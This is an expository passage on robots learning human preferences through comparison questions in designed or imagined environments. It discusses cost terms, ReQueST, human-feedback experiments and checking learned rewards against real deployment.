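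### Scenes that people can judge

Information gain favours questions where one route is clearly better by the person's own standards. But a question can also be hard because the person can't tell what is happening in the scene, and the formula doesn't measure that. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how accurately it models the human.

According to *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), the questions that robots choose in order to learn efficiently are often misleading or confusing. The paper also treats questions as information that people use to work out what the robot has learned so far. Designed environments complicate this inference, because an operator who sees one grass-covered town after another might reasonably conclude that the robot has learned nothing from their earlier answers. A short note that the town is invented might prevent this misunderstanding,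 but it might also lead the operator to take the choice less seriously.

The learner can charge itself for hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information gain, which can reflect how long a question takes to answer or how difficult it is to interpret. The robot stops asking when even the best question costs more than it is worth. In their simulations, the cost was

c = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference),

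where ε is a constant and the differences ignore signs. This favours pairs that differ mainly in one respect. It was designed for a fixed environment, though, and in an adjustable one it would add to the problem of scale. If the features keep their units, the cost is ε − 2 in the town with 4 metres of grass and ε − 4 in the doubled town, so the larger scene counts as easier.

A better penalty for designed environments would depend on how unfamiliar the scene looks. ReQueST's realism term works this way. Reddy and colleagues varied its weight in a task where the learner had to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4, but the training environment contained only 5 to 9. A moderate weight worked best. When the weight was too high, the learner kept to familiar images, and when it was too low, the learner produced less useful ones. The labels again came from simulated users.

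In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, and in one version it also had to avoid falling off the edge. A neural network learned to predict what the agent would see after each action. Contractors watched short clips of these predictions and drew a curve for each clip to show how good the situation was from moment to moment. Rahtz and colleagues stress that people can give meaningful feedback only on high-quality clips, and they trained the network to stay accurate over many steps. In one example, it correctly predicted that a gate would open when the agent stepped on a button.

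The feedback was good enough to train an agent that collected two of the three apples on average. In the arena with an edge, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, depending on the version of the arena. But the contractors were following instructions about what to reward, chiefly getting closer to an apple and staying away from danger, so the experiment shows that people can understand imagined scenes well enough to apply a rule. Whether such scenes bring out the preferences people would have in the real place remains open.

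Participants in CRED's user study rated its questions easiest, but both tasks varied only street surfaces or objects on a table, which a picture can show. A still image can't show the wind in Lunar Lander, and only simulated users answered questions about that task. A person comparing two landings in a strong wind would need to see the wind pushing the lander, or at least be told the wind speed, to judge whether a hard landing was careless.

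### Covering the places where the robot will work

He and Dragan note that their method works best when the environments available during development include every situation the robot will meet later. If deployment is very different, the robot could fail in ways nobody anticipated. They list realistic distributions of environments as an open problem.

If the other assumptions hold, designed environments don't have to resemble the real ones. With a linear reward and known features, the weights on length and grass determined from the two-route towns would apply to every town made of paving and grass, however large. Tung and colleagues' street-map experiment relied on this. Travel times ranged from 2 to 5 in training and from 0.1 to 291 in the tests, and changes in elevation in the tests were up to almost five times as large as in training. The learned rewards still worked because the simulated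 users traded time against distance at the same rate on both maps.

A real customer might hardly notice a three-minute delay but cancel the order after an hour-long one. No single weight on travel time can describe both reactions. A learner that had asked only about short delays would mispredict reactions to long ones, and the answers would not reveal the error, since a straight line can fit the reactions to short delays well. Designers should include more environments like those of deployment in the search the less they trust the model.

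Restricting the learner to realistic towns conflicts with the search for information. If grass and detours always occur together in those towns, the learner can't tell how each affects the reward. Reddy and colleagues found that the best compromise depends on how much the deployment environment differs from the training environment, which the learner may not know in advance. One option is to keep each setting within its real range but allow unusual combinations. If the town has 4-metre stretches of grass, the parcel robot could then ask about 4 metres of grass on a short cut, but not about 400 metres.

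### Imagined scenes and built ones

Comparisons are well suited to unusual environments because the person only has to look at the trajectories. A simulator can resurface a street in a moment, and the operator can judge a route across it without anyone driving there or getting hurt in a crash. Demonstrations are harder to collect because the person has to act in the altered environment. This requires either a simulator that responds to their controls quickly enough to steer by, or changes to the real place. Moving a laptop on a real kitchen table may take seconds and is no harder than moving it in a simulator, but laying grass across a real street is much harder.

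Imagined scenes also take human effort to produce. In Rahtz and colleagues' experiment, 20 contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide data for the learned simulator, while the feedback on imagined scenes took only 10 hours. Most of the remaining accidents also happened during this exploration, because the contractors sometimes fell off the edge. Leaving these falls out of the training data did not significantly change the agent's safety, so the simulator could be trained without examples of the accidents it was meant to prevent.

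Reusing the simulator reduces the time needed per task, as Reddy and colleagues point out. At these rates, ten tasks in the same arena would need 26 hours each instead of 170. But a simulator learned from one place only models what happens there. It can put the agent in an unusual position more reliably than it can predict the effect of stronger gravity or a surface absent from its training data. A designer has to supply the physics for changes of that kind. CRED's street maps don't have this problem because changing a surface only means changing a number in the list of features.

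A learner could ask most of its questions in designed towns, which are easy to produce, and keep a few for routes in the town where the robot will work, to see whether the learned weights predict the answers. For example, a robot working for the operator who minds only wet grass might learn from dry simulated towns that grass is harmless. On a wet day in the real town, with 4 metres of grass, it would predict an 88% chance that the operator chooses the short route, when the true chance is 12%. If the robot asked four such questions on separate deliveries and raised an alarm when the operator picked the long route at least three times, it would catch the error 93% of the time. If the learned weights were right, it would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. The alarm wouldn't show whether the cause was the weather, a missing feature or a misleading picture, but the designer would know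 to investigate before the robot made its deliveries alone.
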